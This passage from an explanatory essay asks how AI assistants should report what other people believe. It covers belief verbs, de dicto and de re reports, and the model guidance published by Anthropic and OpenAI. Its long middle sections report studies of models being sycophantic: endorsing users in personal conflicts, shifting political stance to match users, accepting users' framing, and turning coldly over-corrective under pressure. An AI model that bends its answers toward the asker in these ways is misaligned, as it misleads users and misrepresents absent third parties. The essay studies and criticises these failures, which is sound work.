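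The format may also exaggerate the problem. Hardly anyone says "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" unless they want to hear whether *p* is true, and a model that must choose a single letter can't both confirm the belief and correct it, as it could in a conversation. But James Zou, the senior author of the KaBLE study, describes a similar failure in ordinary chat. In Stanford University's interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, he imagines telling ChatGPT that humans use only 10% of their brains and then asking what fraction he believes they use. He says ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth, but doesn't answer the question.

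Sam's question about Ruth is a third-person question, the easier kind. The failure matters more when Ruth uses the assistant herself, for example to turn her notes into a speech or to summarise what she has said so far. If it silently changes her "half" to "a tenth", she may not notice until she is speaking at the meeting.

#### How strongly the speaker puts it

Nguyen and Salim tried 18 ways of expressing a belief. The gap between accuracy on true and false claims averaged 28 percentage points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". The five largest models confirmed at least 73% of beliefs, true or false, when the speaker claimed to be anywhere from "0% confident" to "80% confident". At "100% confident", their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5 points. Models may be more inclined to correct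 a speaker who rules out being wrong.

The result for "vaguely remember" is hard to interpret because "remember" is usually factive, and many people would say that you can't remember something that never happened. A model that answers "no" when the claim is false may be right about what the verb means, although the answer key marks it wrong.

### The choice of verb

An assistant that has registered Ruth's belief still has to choose a verb for it. Five common choices commit it to different things.

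| Report | What it adds about Ruth | What it adds about permits |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruth believes that permits fell by half." | She holds this view. | Nothing. |
| "Ruth claims that permits fell by half." | She said so, and may or may not mean it. | A hint that the reporter doubts it. |
| "Ruth admits that permits fell by half." | She said so, and would rather not have. | They did. |
| "Ruth realises that permits fell by half." | She holds this view and is right. | They did. |
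| "Ruth wrongly believes that permits fell by half." | She holds this view and is mistaken. | They did not. |

"Claims" describes what Ruth said, so it suits cases where her words are on record but her sincerity is in doubt. It also tends to make her sound unreliable. If the assistant writes that Ruth "claims" and Sam "points out", it takes Sam's side even if it quotes both accurately. The assistant can avoid this by using the same verb for both.

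"Admits" is the worst choice for Ruth because it presents the false figure as fact and implies that the figure hurts her case, when it is her best argument. The verb would suit a remark that went against her own side, such as that rents in the town have risen faster than wages.

"Wrongly believes" is accurate, since Ruth does hold the belief and it is false. But the assistant rejects her figure with the single word "wrongly" and gives no source, so Sam can't tell whether it checked the town's records or simply disagrees with Ruth. The phrase is also hard to deny clearly. If Ruth replies "I don't wrongly believe that", she could mean that she doesn't believe it or that it isn't wrong.

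Even "believes" isn't completely neutral. In the passages that Trott and colleagues tested, both people and models were more likely to assume that John was mistaken when the passage said "John thinks". An assistant can reduce this effect by saying where the belief comes from. For example, "Ruth told Tuesday's meeting that permits had fallen by half" gives Sam something to check and doesn't suggest an opinion about the figure.

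The wording of a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood, and worded every falsehood in 19 ways. They then asked 18 open models whether each original fact and each falsehood was true. Reports of belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive wordings. Appeals to authority and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive.

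This is reassuring about belief reports, because the models mostly treated a brother's opinion about France as the poor evidence it is. The risk is greater when Sam pastes in Ruth's own leaflet, which may well include the line "Remember that permits fell by half!" Introducing the text with "Ruth's leaflet reads" should help mark the figure as hers. The models in this study had 1 to 30 billion parameters, and the larger ones were harder to persuade, so the risk is probably smaller in the assistants that most people use.

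### The holder's terms and the reporter's terms

A report can use the right verb and still describe the belief in words the believer would reject. Philosophers distinguish a *de dicto* report, which gives the belief in the believer's own terms, from a *de re* report, which identifies what the belief is about but may describe it in different terms. The Latin phrases mean roughly "about what is said" and "about the thing".

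Many Americans call the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-care law, "Obamacare". Suppose a voter named Dale thinks the Affordable Care Act and Obamacare are different laws and dislikes only Obamacare.

- *De dicto*: "Dale believes that Obamacare raises insurance premiums." Dale would agree with this sentence.
- *De re*: "Dale believes that the Affordable Care Act raises insurance premiums." This is true in the sense that the law Dale has in mind is the Affordable Care Act. Dale would deny it, though.

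One way to tell a *de re* report from a *de dicto* one is to replace a name in it with another name for the same thing. This makes no difference to a *de re* report, which is about the thing itself, but it can make a true *de dicto* report false, because Dale thinks the two names refer to different laws.

Some sentences can be read either way. "Ruth believes that someone on the council takes bribes" may mean that she suspects corruption without knowing who is involved, or that she suspects a particular person. Logicians show the difference with the symbol ∃*x*, which means "there is someone, *x*, such that":

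- *De dicto*: B(Ruth, ∃*x*(*x* is on the council and *x* takes bribes))
- *De re*: ∃*x*(*x* is on the council and B(Ruth, *x* takes bribes))

In the *de dicto* formula, everything about the council is part of what Ruth believes. In the *de re* formula, "is on the council" is the reporter's description, and Ruth may not know that the person she suspects is a councillor. If Ruth had nobody in mind and an assistant gives Sam the *de re* version, it falsely tells him that she suspects a particular person.

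In politics, opposing sides often use different words for the same people or policies. Some voters say they want the government to deport illegal immigrants, and others say they want it to protect undocumented workers. If an assistant writes that voters want to "deport undocumented workers" or "protect illegal immigrants", it may be referring to the right people, but it describes each group's aim in its opponents' words. The voters themselves wouldn't put it that way, and the person asking doesn't learn how they see the issue.

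A *de dicto* report is therefore the safer default for describing what someone thinks. A *de re* report is useful when the person asking wouldn't recognise the believer's terms, or needs to know which actual law or person the belief concerns. The assistant can then give both: "Dale opposes what he calls Obamacare, which is the same law as the Affordable Care Act. He thinks they are two laws."

"Ruth is worried about the fall in permits, which was a tenth" is a bad report of Ruth's view if the number is the assistant's, because Sam will probably read it as part of what she believes. The assistant should give the number in a separate sentence. Someone might use the distinction to defend the original sentence as a *de re* report, since the fall happened, was a tenth, and worries Ruth, but that wouldn't prevent Sam's misreading.

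### Where a correction belongs

A good answer to Sam gives Ruth's figure in one sentence and the figure from the town's records in the next. Ruth can check the first sentence, and anyone with the records can check the second. If the records turn out to be incomplete, only the second needs changing. Sam can also repeat Ruth's view without passing on the assistant's opinion of it.

The attribution should normally come first, because it answers the question. For first-person beliefs, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School similarly recommends in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* that the system register what the speaker believes and then, if appropriate, verify the fact. If Ruth asked the assistant to summarise her position, it could write "You said that permits fell by half" and then mention the records.

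Whether the assistant should add the second sentence depends mostly on what the asker is likely to do with the answer. Sam is about to debate the cap in public and may repeat the figure or try to rebut it, so he needs to know that it is wrong. Someone who asks what Ptolemy believed about the sun doesn't need to be told that the earth orbits the sun. If the false belief is about the safe dose of a medicine, the assistant should correct it even if nobody asked.

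The assistant also needs good enough evidence to correct a belief. The town's records can show how many permits it issued, but not whether a rent cap is fair. If Ruth believes that the cap is unfair to people who saved for years to buy a flat to let, the assistant has nothing to correct. Adding "however, many economists and tenants disagree" would start a debate with her when the question was about what she believes. The assistant also shouldn't dispute a prediction, such as that the cap will drive builders away, unless it labels its reply as evidence on a disputed question.

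Accurate corrections can still be unfair if the assistant makes them selectively. Suppose Ruth and Sam disagree about a rent cap, and each believes a false figure. Sam thinks the neighbouring town's rents fell by a fifth after the cap, when they actually stayed level. Correcting only Ruth's figure would make her side look careless, so the assistant should apply the same threshold for correction to both.

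### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

The two companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's document for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), dated January 21, 2026. Anthropic uses it in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance. In it, Anthropic mostly favours judgment over fixed rules.

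The constitution's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, in which a speaker puts something forward as true in their own voice. In a performative assertion, both sides understand that the speaker is not directly expressing their own views. If a user asks for a persuasive essay or a list of counterarguments, Claude isn't lying when it writes things it doesn't believe.

An assistant that says "Ruth believes that permits fell by half" is making a sincere assertion about Ruth. Honesty requires the assertion to describe her belief accurately, whether or not permits fell. So a model that confirms that a user holds a false belief in KaBLE does not violate this requirement. If anything, the dishonest answer is "no, you don't believe that", which is a false statement about the user.

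The constitution's tarot example covers answers that leave out "believes". If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The context makes clear that Claude is answering within the practice, and the user can always ask directly whether Claude thinks tarot works. Anthropic wants Claude to take more care where harm is possible, as with alternative medicine.

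A long summary of Ruth's position works the same way. After an opening such as "Ruth's case against the cap is as follows", the assistant can write "permits fell by half" without adding "she believes" every time. But if Sam copies the third paragraph into a leaflet without that opening, the figure becomes a plain statement of fact. Repeating "Ruth says" beside each checkable number adds few words and makes this less likely.

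Some evidence suggests that models detect such frames. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. It sounds absurd because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether sentences of this kind made sense. In one version, a woman called Robin sincerely asserts "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In another, she reads the first half aloud from a school worksheet and adds the second half as her own comment.

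When Robin was reading the words aloud rather than asserting them, the share of "yes" answers was 53 percentage points higher if the models reasoned first and 40 points higher if they didn't. For an ordinary sentence that made sense either way, the increases were 6 and 15 points. The models therefore responded to whether Robin was asserting the words or reading them. But they may have done this without thinking about Robin, since they often recalled Moore's paradox as a known rule in their reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. Judging somebody else's sentence is also easier than keeping a frame clear through several pages of one's own writing.

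Under its constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on political topics, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and not volunteer its own opinions. It should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults. The preference for neutral terms can conflict with *de dicto* reporting, because the believer's own terms are often loaded. An assistant can keep those terms without adopting them as its own by using quotation marks or a phrase such as "what she calls".

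OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) announced a version that committed the company to "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) reorganised the document around five values for models: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency and acting with care.

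According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty means that the model should truthfully describe its own knowledge, actions and doubts. When the assistant attributes a belief to Ruth, that would include making clear whether she stated it or the assistant inferred it. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which is a reason to tell Sam about the records and let him decide what to do with them.

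The new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may consider how users would respond to information they have overlooked, and may raise that information with them. But it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

OpenAI wrote that passage about users' intentions, but the reasoning also applies to other people's beliefs. An assistant may have good reason to think Ruth would drop her figure if she saw the town's records. But until she changes her mind, the correct answer to Sam's question is still that she believes permits fell by half.

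## Sycophancy toward the asker and charity toward the person described

An assistant with good evidence about what Ruth thinks can still misreport it by favouring Sam, who is asking, or by favouring Ruth. Sycophancy means bending an answer toward what the asker believes or wants to hear. Charity means choosing the interpretation that makes what a person says as reasonable or true as possible. If Sam dislikes Ruth's position, sycophancy will tend to make her look worse than she is, and charity will tend to make her look better.

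### How models become sycophantic

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with training on human approval. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these choices, then use its scores to train the assistant through reinforcement learning. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the assistant learns to agree.

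Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and preference models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the preference datasets developers use in training also reward less obvious kinds of sycophancy.

But preference training may not cause most of the sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Each model first learned to predict text, then learned from examples of good answers, and then went through preference training. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, which gave nine comparisons of scores before and after preference training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training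 raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, SmolLM3 scored 71% when it could only predict text, 92% after learning from examples, and 92% after preference training.

Human approval could still be a cause, because developers choose the example answers and may pick ones that people like, or take them from assistants that have already been through preference training. The three models also had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. But the results make it unlikely that fixing preference training alone would remove sycophancy.

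In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) doubt that models agree with users to win approval. They gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from a source that seemed reliable than when it was the user's own belief. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer also made little difference. Models trying to please the user should have agreed less when the user couldn't see their answers.

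Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's unsupported word as stronger evidence than it is. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so some of the influence was specific to the user.

This complicates Sam's case, because what he writes about Ruth is evidence about her. The assistant should use what he reports, such as that she has spoken against the cap at three meetings, but if he guesses that she opposes it to help the landlords, it should treat that as his guess.

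Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule for separating the two. They call an answer sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a leading question.
2. The answer shifts toward that cue.
3. The shift makes the answer less sound, for example by overstating how certain something is or leaving out a correction that it needed.

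Under this rule, agreement and warmth are not sycophantic in themselves, and an answer can be sycophantic without containing a factual error. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is unclear how consistently people can apply it.

### Advice about personal conflicts

People who ask for advice about a quarrel are also asking, at least indirectly, about the person they quarrelled with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The study included 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of them, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

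The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of such a post and read a reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Some participants got replies endorsing their behaviour, and others got replies criticising it. After the live chats, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

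The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's perspective. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the endorsing chatbot considered that perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. Participants don't seem to have noticed, since about as many described the endorsing chatbot as objective or unbiased in their written comments (7%) as the critical one (8%).

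Both chatbots were versions of GPT-4o, one told to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. It is hard to tell someone they treated a friend badly without mentioning the friend, so some of the difference probably comes from the instruction to criticise. A neutral chatbot would have shown how much, but the experiments didn't include one.

The result also concerns how often the other person came up, and a chatbot could mention someone often but describe them wrongly. Still, if Sam complains about an argument with Ruth and the reply discusses his feelings but not her reasons, he keeps whatever idea of her reasons he started with.

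### Political cues

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics from the United States, Britain and Australia. They measured ideological mimicry, their term for a model's political stance moving toward the one the conversation signals. They varied three factors and placed every answer on a five-point scale.

- *Terminology.* Two versions of a question asked the same thing but used terms from opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models' stance differed by 0.74 points on average.
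- *Premises.* One version of an immigration question might mention pressure on public services, and the other the contribution that migrants make to growth. The average difference was 1.14 points.
- *Identity.* The question stayed the same, but the prompt described the user. In the eight models with enough usable answers, the gap between liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

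Changing the terminology switched which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. The result for premises is harder to interpret, because different premises give a model different things to respond to, so some of the shift may be reasonable. The result for identity is clearer, because a user's politics are not evidence about what immigration policy should be.

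Users may not have to state their politics for a model to infer them. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) traces a user's inferred party to particular activations in an open-weight model and shows that researchers can manipulate that inference. The study defined partisanship as whatever distinguishes the tweets of Republican members of Congress from those of Democratic members, which may not match how ordinary voters write.

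How readily a model sides with a user can depend on the user's politics. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, turned 5,376 debates from Debate.org into conversations with a model, and ran nearly 150,000 more with simulated users. Four open-weight models were more likely to accept arguments from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position.

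In one of the study's examples, a left-wing and a right-wing user both oppose a tax rise, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because they see it as state overreach. The models may therefore have been responding more to the kind of reason than to the kind of person. Further training on different political texts could also largely erase the preference or even reverse it.

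Both studies measured the model's own stance, meaning what it said about a policy or whether it accepted an argument, and not what it said somebody else believes. An assistant might change its view of rent caps to suit Sam and still give everyone the same account of Ruth, or it might keep its view and give Sam a harsher account of her.

### Does the account of another person shift too?

There is little direct evidence on this. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 prompts about ambiguous behaviour, such as a supervisor who has become cold for no obvious reason, and gave each one to three models from early 2025. The narrator was involved in the situation in half of the prompts and described somebody else's situation in the other half. The models built on the narrator's interpretation in 36% of answers when the narrator was involved and 19% when the situation was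 somebody else's.

The difference is 13 of 36 answers against 7 of 36, which could easily be chance, and one researcher did all the coding. More strikingly, only 9 of the 72 answers left the situation as ambiguous as it was. One narrator described a woman who laughed all evening but said goodbye without suggesting another meeting. Gemini replied that there was a "strong possibility" she was interested. Models may therefore be too sure about absent people whoever is asking, and eliminating sycophancy would not fix this.

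Other studies looked at who models blame in a conflict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 Reddit posts. Trivial edits changed the models' verdicts 7.5% of the time, while shifts in narrative point of view changed them 24.3% of the time. They also cite a finding that when each party to a conflict tells its own version, models side with both in nearly half of cases. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that these moral judgments are inconsistent. A verdict in Sam's favour would probably come with a less generous description of Ruth, but these studies didn't test this.

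Sycophancy can extend to reports of what other people think. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which chatbots had fed users' delusions, and found that 3.6% of the chatbots' messages claimed that other people admire the user, which a chatbot can seldom know. These were extreme cases, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

The way Sam asks may also matter. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared two ways of asking whether an argument would persuade someone who had posted an opinion online. Models conceded more readily when they answered *as* that person than when they predicted that person's response. So if Sam asks an assistant to play Ruth and tries his best argument on it, the assistant may give in when the real Ruth would not.

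A good test would hold the evidence about a person constant and change only the asker, which none of the studies above did. Researchers could adapt the design of *BASIL* (2025), which compares a model's estimate when nobody in the prompt holds a belief, when a third party holds it, and when the user holds it. The difference between the last two shows how much it matters that the belief is the user's. For Ruth, researchers could give a model a fixed record of what she has said, and have a supporter of the cap, an opponent and a neutral stranger each ask what she thinks.

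### Charity as a way to understand someone

The philosopher Neil Wilson introduced the term "principle of charity" in 1959 for a rule about interpreting names. Under this rule, an interpreter takes a speaker's "Caesar" to mean whichever person would make the most of the speaker's statements about Caesar true.

Donald Davidson argued that understanding anyone requires charity. An interpreter learning an unknown language can observe which sentences people accept, but what they accept depends on both what the words mean and what they believe. To get started, the interpreter has to assume that the speakers are mostly right about their surroundings, and work out the meanings from there. Davidson wrote in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that if we want to understand others, "we must count them right in most matters".

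In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar sailing boats, so your companion may have mistaken one for the other. But if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they more likely use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch, and have made no mistake about the boat.

An assistant can use this kind of charity with Ruth. If the town issues one permit for a whole block of flats, the number of new homes could have fallen by half while the number of permits fell by a tenth. Ruth might say "permits" but mean homes, which would make her figure right, so it would be worth asking her. But if she wrote "permits issued, down 50%" in her notes, the assistant's only reason to reinterpret her words would be to make her right.

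Davidson didn't think charity would eliminate error. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he asks how sure we can be that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. If they had none of our other beliefs about the earth, it would be unclear whether they were thinking about the earth at all. To be mistaken about something, a person must have many correct beliefs about it. Ruth can be wrong about permits only because she knows what permits are and which town adopted a cap, and her figure can be among the things she gets wrong.

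#### Humanity

Richard Grandy objected in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) that it can be a mistake to aim to interpret what people say as true. In his example, Paul says at a party, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man drinking from a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man is not a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is a philosopher whom Paul cannot see.

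If the goal is to make Paul right, we should take him to be talking about the man he can't see. Grandy thinks this is absurd, because Paul has no way of knowing about that man. He thinks it is better to attribute "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth". Under his alternative, the principle of humanity, interpreters assume that other people's beliefs, desires and surroundings are connected in much the same way as their own. They therefore attribute the errors that a person in that position would make.

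For Ruth, the principle of humanity gives a better answer than a principle of charity based only on truth. If she read in a newspaper that permits had fallen by half, and had no reason to distrust the article, believing the figure was a normal mistake. To believe the correct figure, she would need to have seen records she never opened.

Humanity has its own weakness, because interpreters can misjudge how similar other people are to them. An interpreter who trusts newspapers may assume that Ruth does too. In the Bayesian terms of the earlier sections, humanity helps set the prior, and Ruth's words and actions should be able to override it.

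#### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting behaviour, which he sets out most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. The predictor then expects it to do what best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. For example, one can predict many of a chess program's moves without knowing how it works, by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are.

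The strategy attributes mostly true beliefs, since an agent ought to believe what its experience has shown it. Dennett holds that attributing a false belief requires a special story about how the error arose. In Ruth's case, that story is the newspaper article. An assistant that didn't know about the article would have to predict that she believes the correct figure or has no view, then drop that prediction as soon as she said "half".

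Stephen Stich argued that this strategy works badly for real people, who are often irrational. In his example, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter, and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. A perfectly rational seller would not do that, so it is unclear what belief to attribute to him under the intentional stance. Stich thinks the boy has a false belief, which psychology should be able to describe. Dennett replied that when someone's reasoning breaks down, there may be no precise answer to what they believed at that moment. An assistant can allow for that possibility without taking a side. If Ruth says "half" on Monday and "a third" on Tuesday, it can report both statements instead of working out a single figure that a consistent person would hold.

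### Charity and steelmanning

Charity in the sense above helps to work out what someone means, whereas a steelman is a tool for argument. The best case against a rent cap can draw on economists Ruth has never heard of, but an answer to "What does Ruth think?" should report Ruth's own views.

New information about Ruth can help distinguish a charitable interpretation from a steelman. If her diary showed that she opposes the cap because she can't stand the councillor who proposed it, a charitable interpretation that credited her with concerns about housing supply would be wrong, but a steelman based on housing supply would be as strong as before.

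Rapoport's rules mix the two. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed that debaters should first show opponents that they have understood them, then identify the conditions under which the opponent's view would be valid, and try to get each side to see the other as similar to itself. Dennett turned this advice into four rules in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013):

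1. Restate the other person's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List any points of agreement, especially unusual ones.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

These are good rules for a debate, and the first rightly lets the person who holds the view judge the restatement. But someone who wishes they had thought of putting it that way did not think of it themselves. If an assistant offers Ruth an argument about returns on investment, she may happily adopt it, but her thanks would not show that it was already her argument. To check a report of her beliefs, one would have to ask her a different question, such as "Is this what you already thought?"

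Charity can also lead an assistant to replace Ruth's figure with the true one. If it assumes she is sensible and well informed, it may tell Sam that she is concerned about a 10% fall. This false report makes her sound more reasonable than she is.

The favour may not help Ruth, either. If Sam knew she believed the figure was half, he could show her the town's records, which might quickly settle one of their disagreements. If he thinks she already knows the true figure and opposes the cap anyway, he has no reason to show her the records.

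### When the holder is asking

When Ruth is the one asking, an accurate account of her view can look like sycophancy. "You believe that permits fell by half" correctly reports her belief, but a reader who skims it, or a grader looking for agreement with false claims, may take it as support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues left a neutral condition out of their experiments partly because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

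Li and colleagues' rule works well in this case. Ruth has given a cue, but reporting the belief as hers does not move the answer toward endorsing it, so the answer is not sycophantic. It would become sycophantic if the assistant then wrote her speech as though the figure were correct and didn't mention the records.

A developer who simply penalised agreement would miss this distinction. The assistant might become cold, learn to correct Ruth before answering her question, or learn to deny that she believes what she says she believes, which is the failure KaBLE measures.

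*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this kind of overcorrection that scores yielding to the user separately from acknowledging the user. The table applies this scoring to an invented case in which Ruth says people laughed at her figure and asks for help with her speech.

| | Acknowledges what Ruth said | Ignores what Ruth said |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to the evidence** | "I'm sorry they laughed. The speech says half, but the town's records show a tenth, so I'd change that line." | "The figure is wrong. The records show a tenth." |
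| **Yields** | "I'm sorry they laughed. Your figure is right, and they should have listened." | "The figure is right. Here is the speech." |

A test that measured only yielding would give both answers in the top row the same score. Pulipaka and colleagues call the cold answer the "paternalism trap". Their test has 500 scenarios, each with a simulated user who keeps pressuring the model over ten turns. Seven rules cover sycophancy, including one that the model *should* change its position when the user brings new evidence. Three cover validation, including one that the model must represent the user's account without inventing, exaggerating or dismissing anything.

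In tests under sustained pressure, eight widely used models tended to give in to the user, or to become cold when instructed to put accuracy first. The failure rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary conversation, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, if only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. Another language model also scored the responses. Still, the two kinds of failure need different training, and a single sycophancy score would not distinguish them.

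Shapira and colleagues found a related problem, in which a model that resists users' suggestions also resists credible sources. Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, since it adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. Instructions not to be sycophantic also made models less likely to follow credible sources. An assistant with this fault might keep saying that Ruth believes "half" after Sam has pasted in her published correction.

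### When an opponent is asking

When Sam asks about Ruth, he may expect to hear that she is foolish or selfish. If the assistant charitably describes her as an ordinary person who believed a newspaper, he may be displeased and, if he rates the answer, give it a low score. Ruth never sees the answer, so she can't rate it. In training on approval, the asker therefore judges a description of someone else, whereas under Rapoport's first rule the person described is the judge.

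Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is. Its size would depend on whether the people who rate answers want their opponents disparaged or explained. Some probably want an explanation, especially if they are about to debate an opponent and would be embarrassed to misstate the opponent's position.

Sam can also put his view of Ruth into the question, as in "Why does Ruth care more about landlords than tenants?" An assistant that lists possible reasons has accepted his premise. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues found that models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies to requests for advice, compared with 60% for people. In one of their examples, a user asks how to approach a "difficult coworker", and a model can easily give advice without asking whether the coworker is difficult.

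The rule from Li and colleagues also covers this case. Sam's question is a cue, and the answer shifts toward it even though the assistant has no evidence that Ruth cares more about landlords. The answer would be sycophantic even if the assistant strongly disagreed with Sam about the rent cap. A better answer would begin, "I don't know that she does. She has said that she expects less building."

FIGS covers some of these cases. In the example Pulipaka and colleagues use to explain their rules, the user is a team leader who is angry with a colleague for missing a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. A model fails if it calls the colleague malicious without evidence, or if it accepts the accusation because the user is in charge. However, the validation rules require an accurate account only of the user's experience, so a model could describe the colleague's reasons wrongly in a mild and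 plausible way without breaking any rule.

### Testing a way to combine them

One proposal for keeping sycophancy and charity under control is that the assistant should use charity to decide which belief to attribute to someone, use evidence to decide whether to endorse that belief, and let the asker's identity affect neither decision. This works for the simplest version of Ruth's case, in which Ruth, Sam and a stranger each ask what Ruth believes about permits. The assistant should tell all three that she believes permits fell by half and, if they need to know, that the records show a fall of a tenth. Harder cases show that each part of the proposal needs changing.

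*Charity and clear evidence.* An interpreter who relied on charity alone to decide which belief to attribute could credit Ruth with a tenth. Relying on humanity avoids that mistake but can lead to others. Suppose a landlord called Martin has told several friends that he opposes the cap because he wants his poorer tenants to leave. A humane interpreter who didn't know this might guess that he is worried about repair costs, as many landlords are. Once the assistant has good evidence of what he said, it should report his actual reason, even though it is uglier. The assistant should therefore start with evidence about the holder and use humanity only to choose between interpretations that the evidence leaves open.

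If the assistant endorses or rejects beliefs based on evidence alone, it will often be unable to do either with a belief about values, such as Ruth's view on whether a cap is fair. It can then just attribute the view to her.

If Sam is Ruth's brother, he may know that she never trusts that newspaper, and the assistant should take this into account. If Ruth is the asker, her own statement is usually the best evidence of what she believes. The asker's identity can therefore matter because it affects how much they are likely to know, but the assistant shouldn't consider which answer they would enjoy.

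The assistant can change the length, vocabulary and tone of its answer to suit the asker, as long as it doesn't change what it says Ruth believes. Ruth may need help with her speech, Sam may need to know which of her claims he can challenge, and a child may need simpler words.

With these changes, an AI system uses evidence about the holder to decide which belief to attribute, and relies on the principle of humanity where that evidence is missing. It uses evidence about the world to decide whether to endorse a factual belief. It counts what the asker knows, but not what the asker wishes, as evidence.

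This version still doesn't settle what to leave out. Suppose again that nine of Ruth's ten beliefs about housing are true. If Sam asks what she gets wrong, an answer that mentions only her false belief about permits is accurate and answers his question. If he asks what she thinks, the same answer would be a caricature. The assistant could compare its answer with the one it would give a friend of Ruth's who asked the same question. If it would tell the friend about the other nine beliefs, it should tell Sam about them too.

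## Estimating what political groups believe

Suppose Sam asks what opponents of the rent cap believe, instead of what Ruth believes. Hundreds of people in the town oppose it. Some expect it to slow building, some think the council has no business setting rents, and many have never heard of the neighbouring town's permits. A correct answer has to include how many of them hold each view. "Opponents of the cap think permits fell by half" is true of Ruth, but it misreports the group if only one opponent in ten thinks so.

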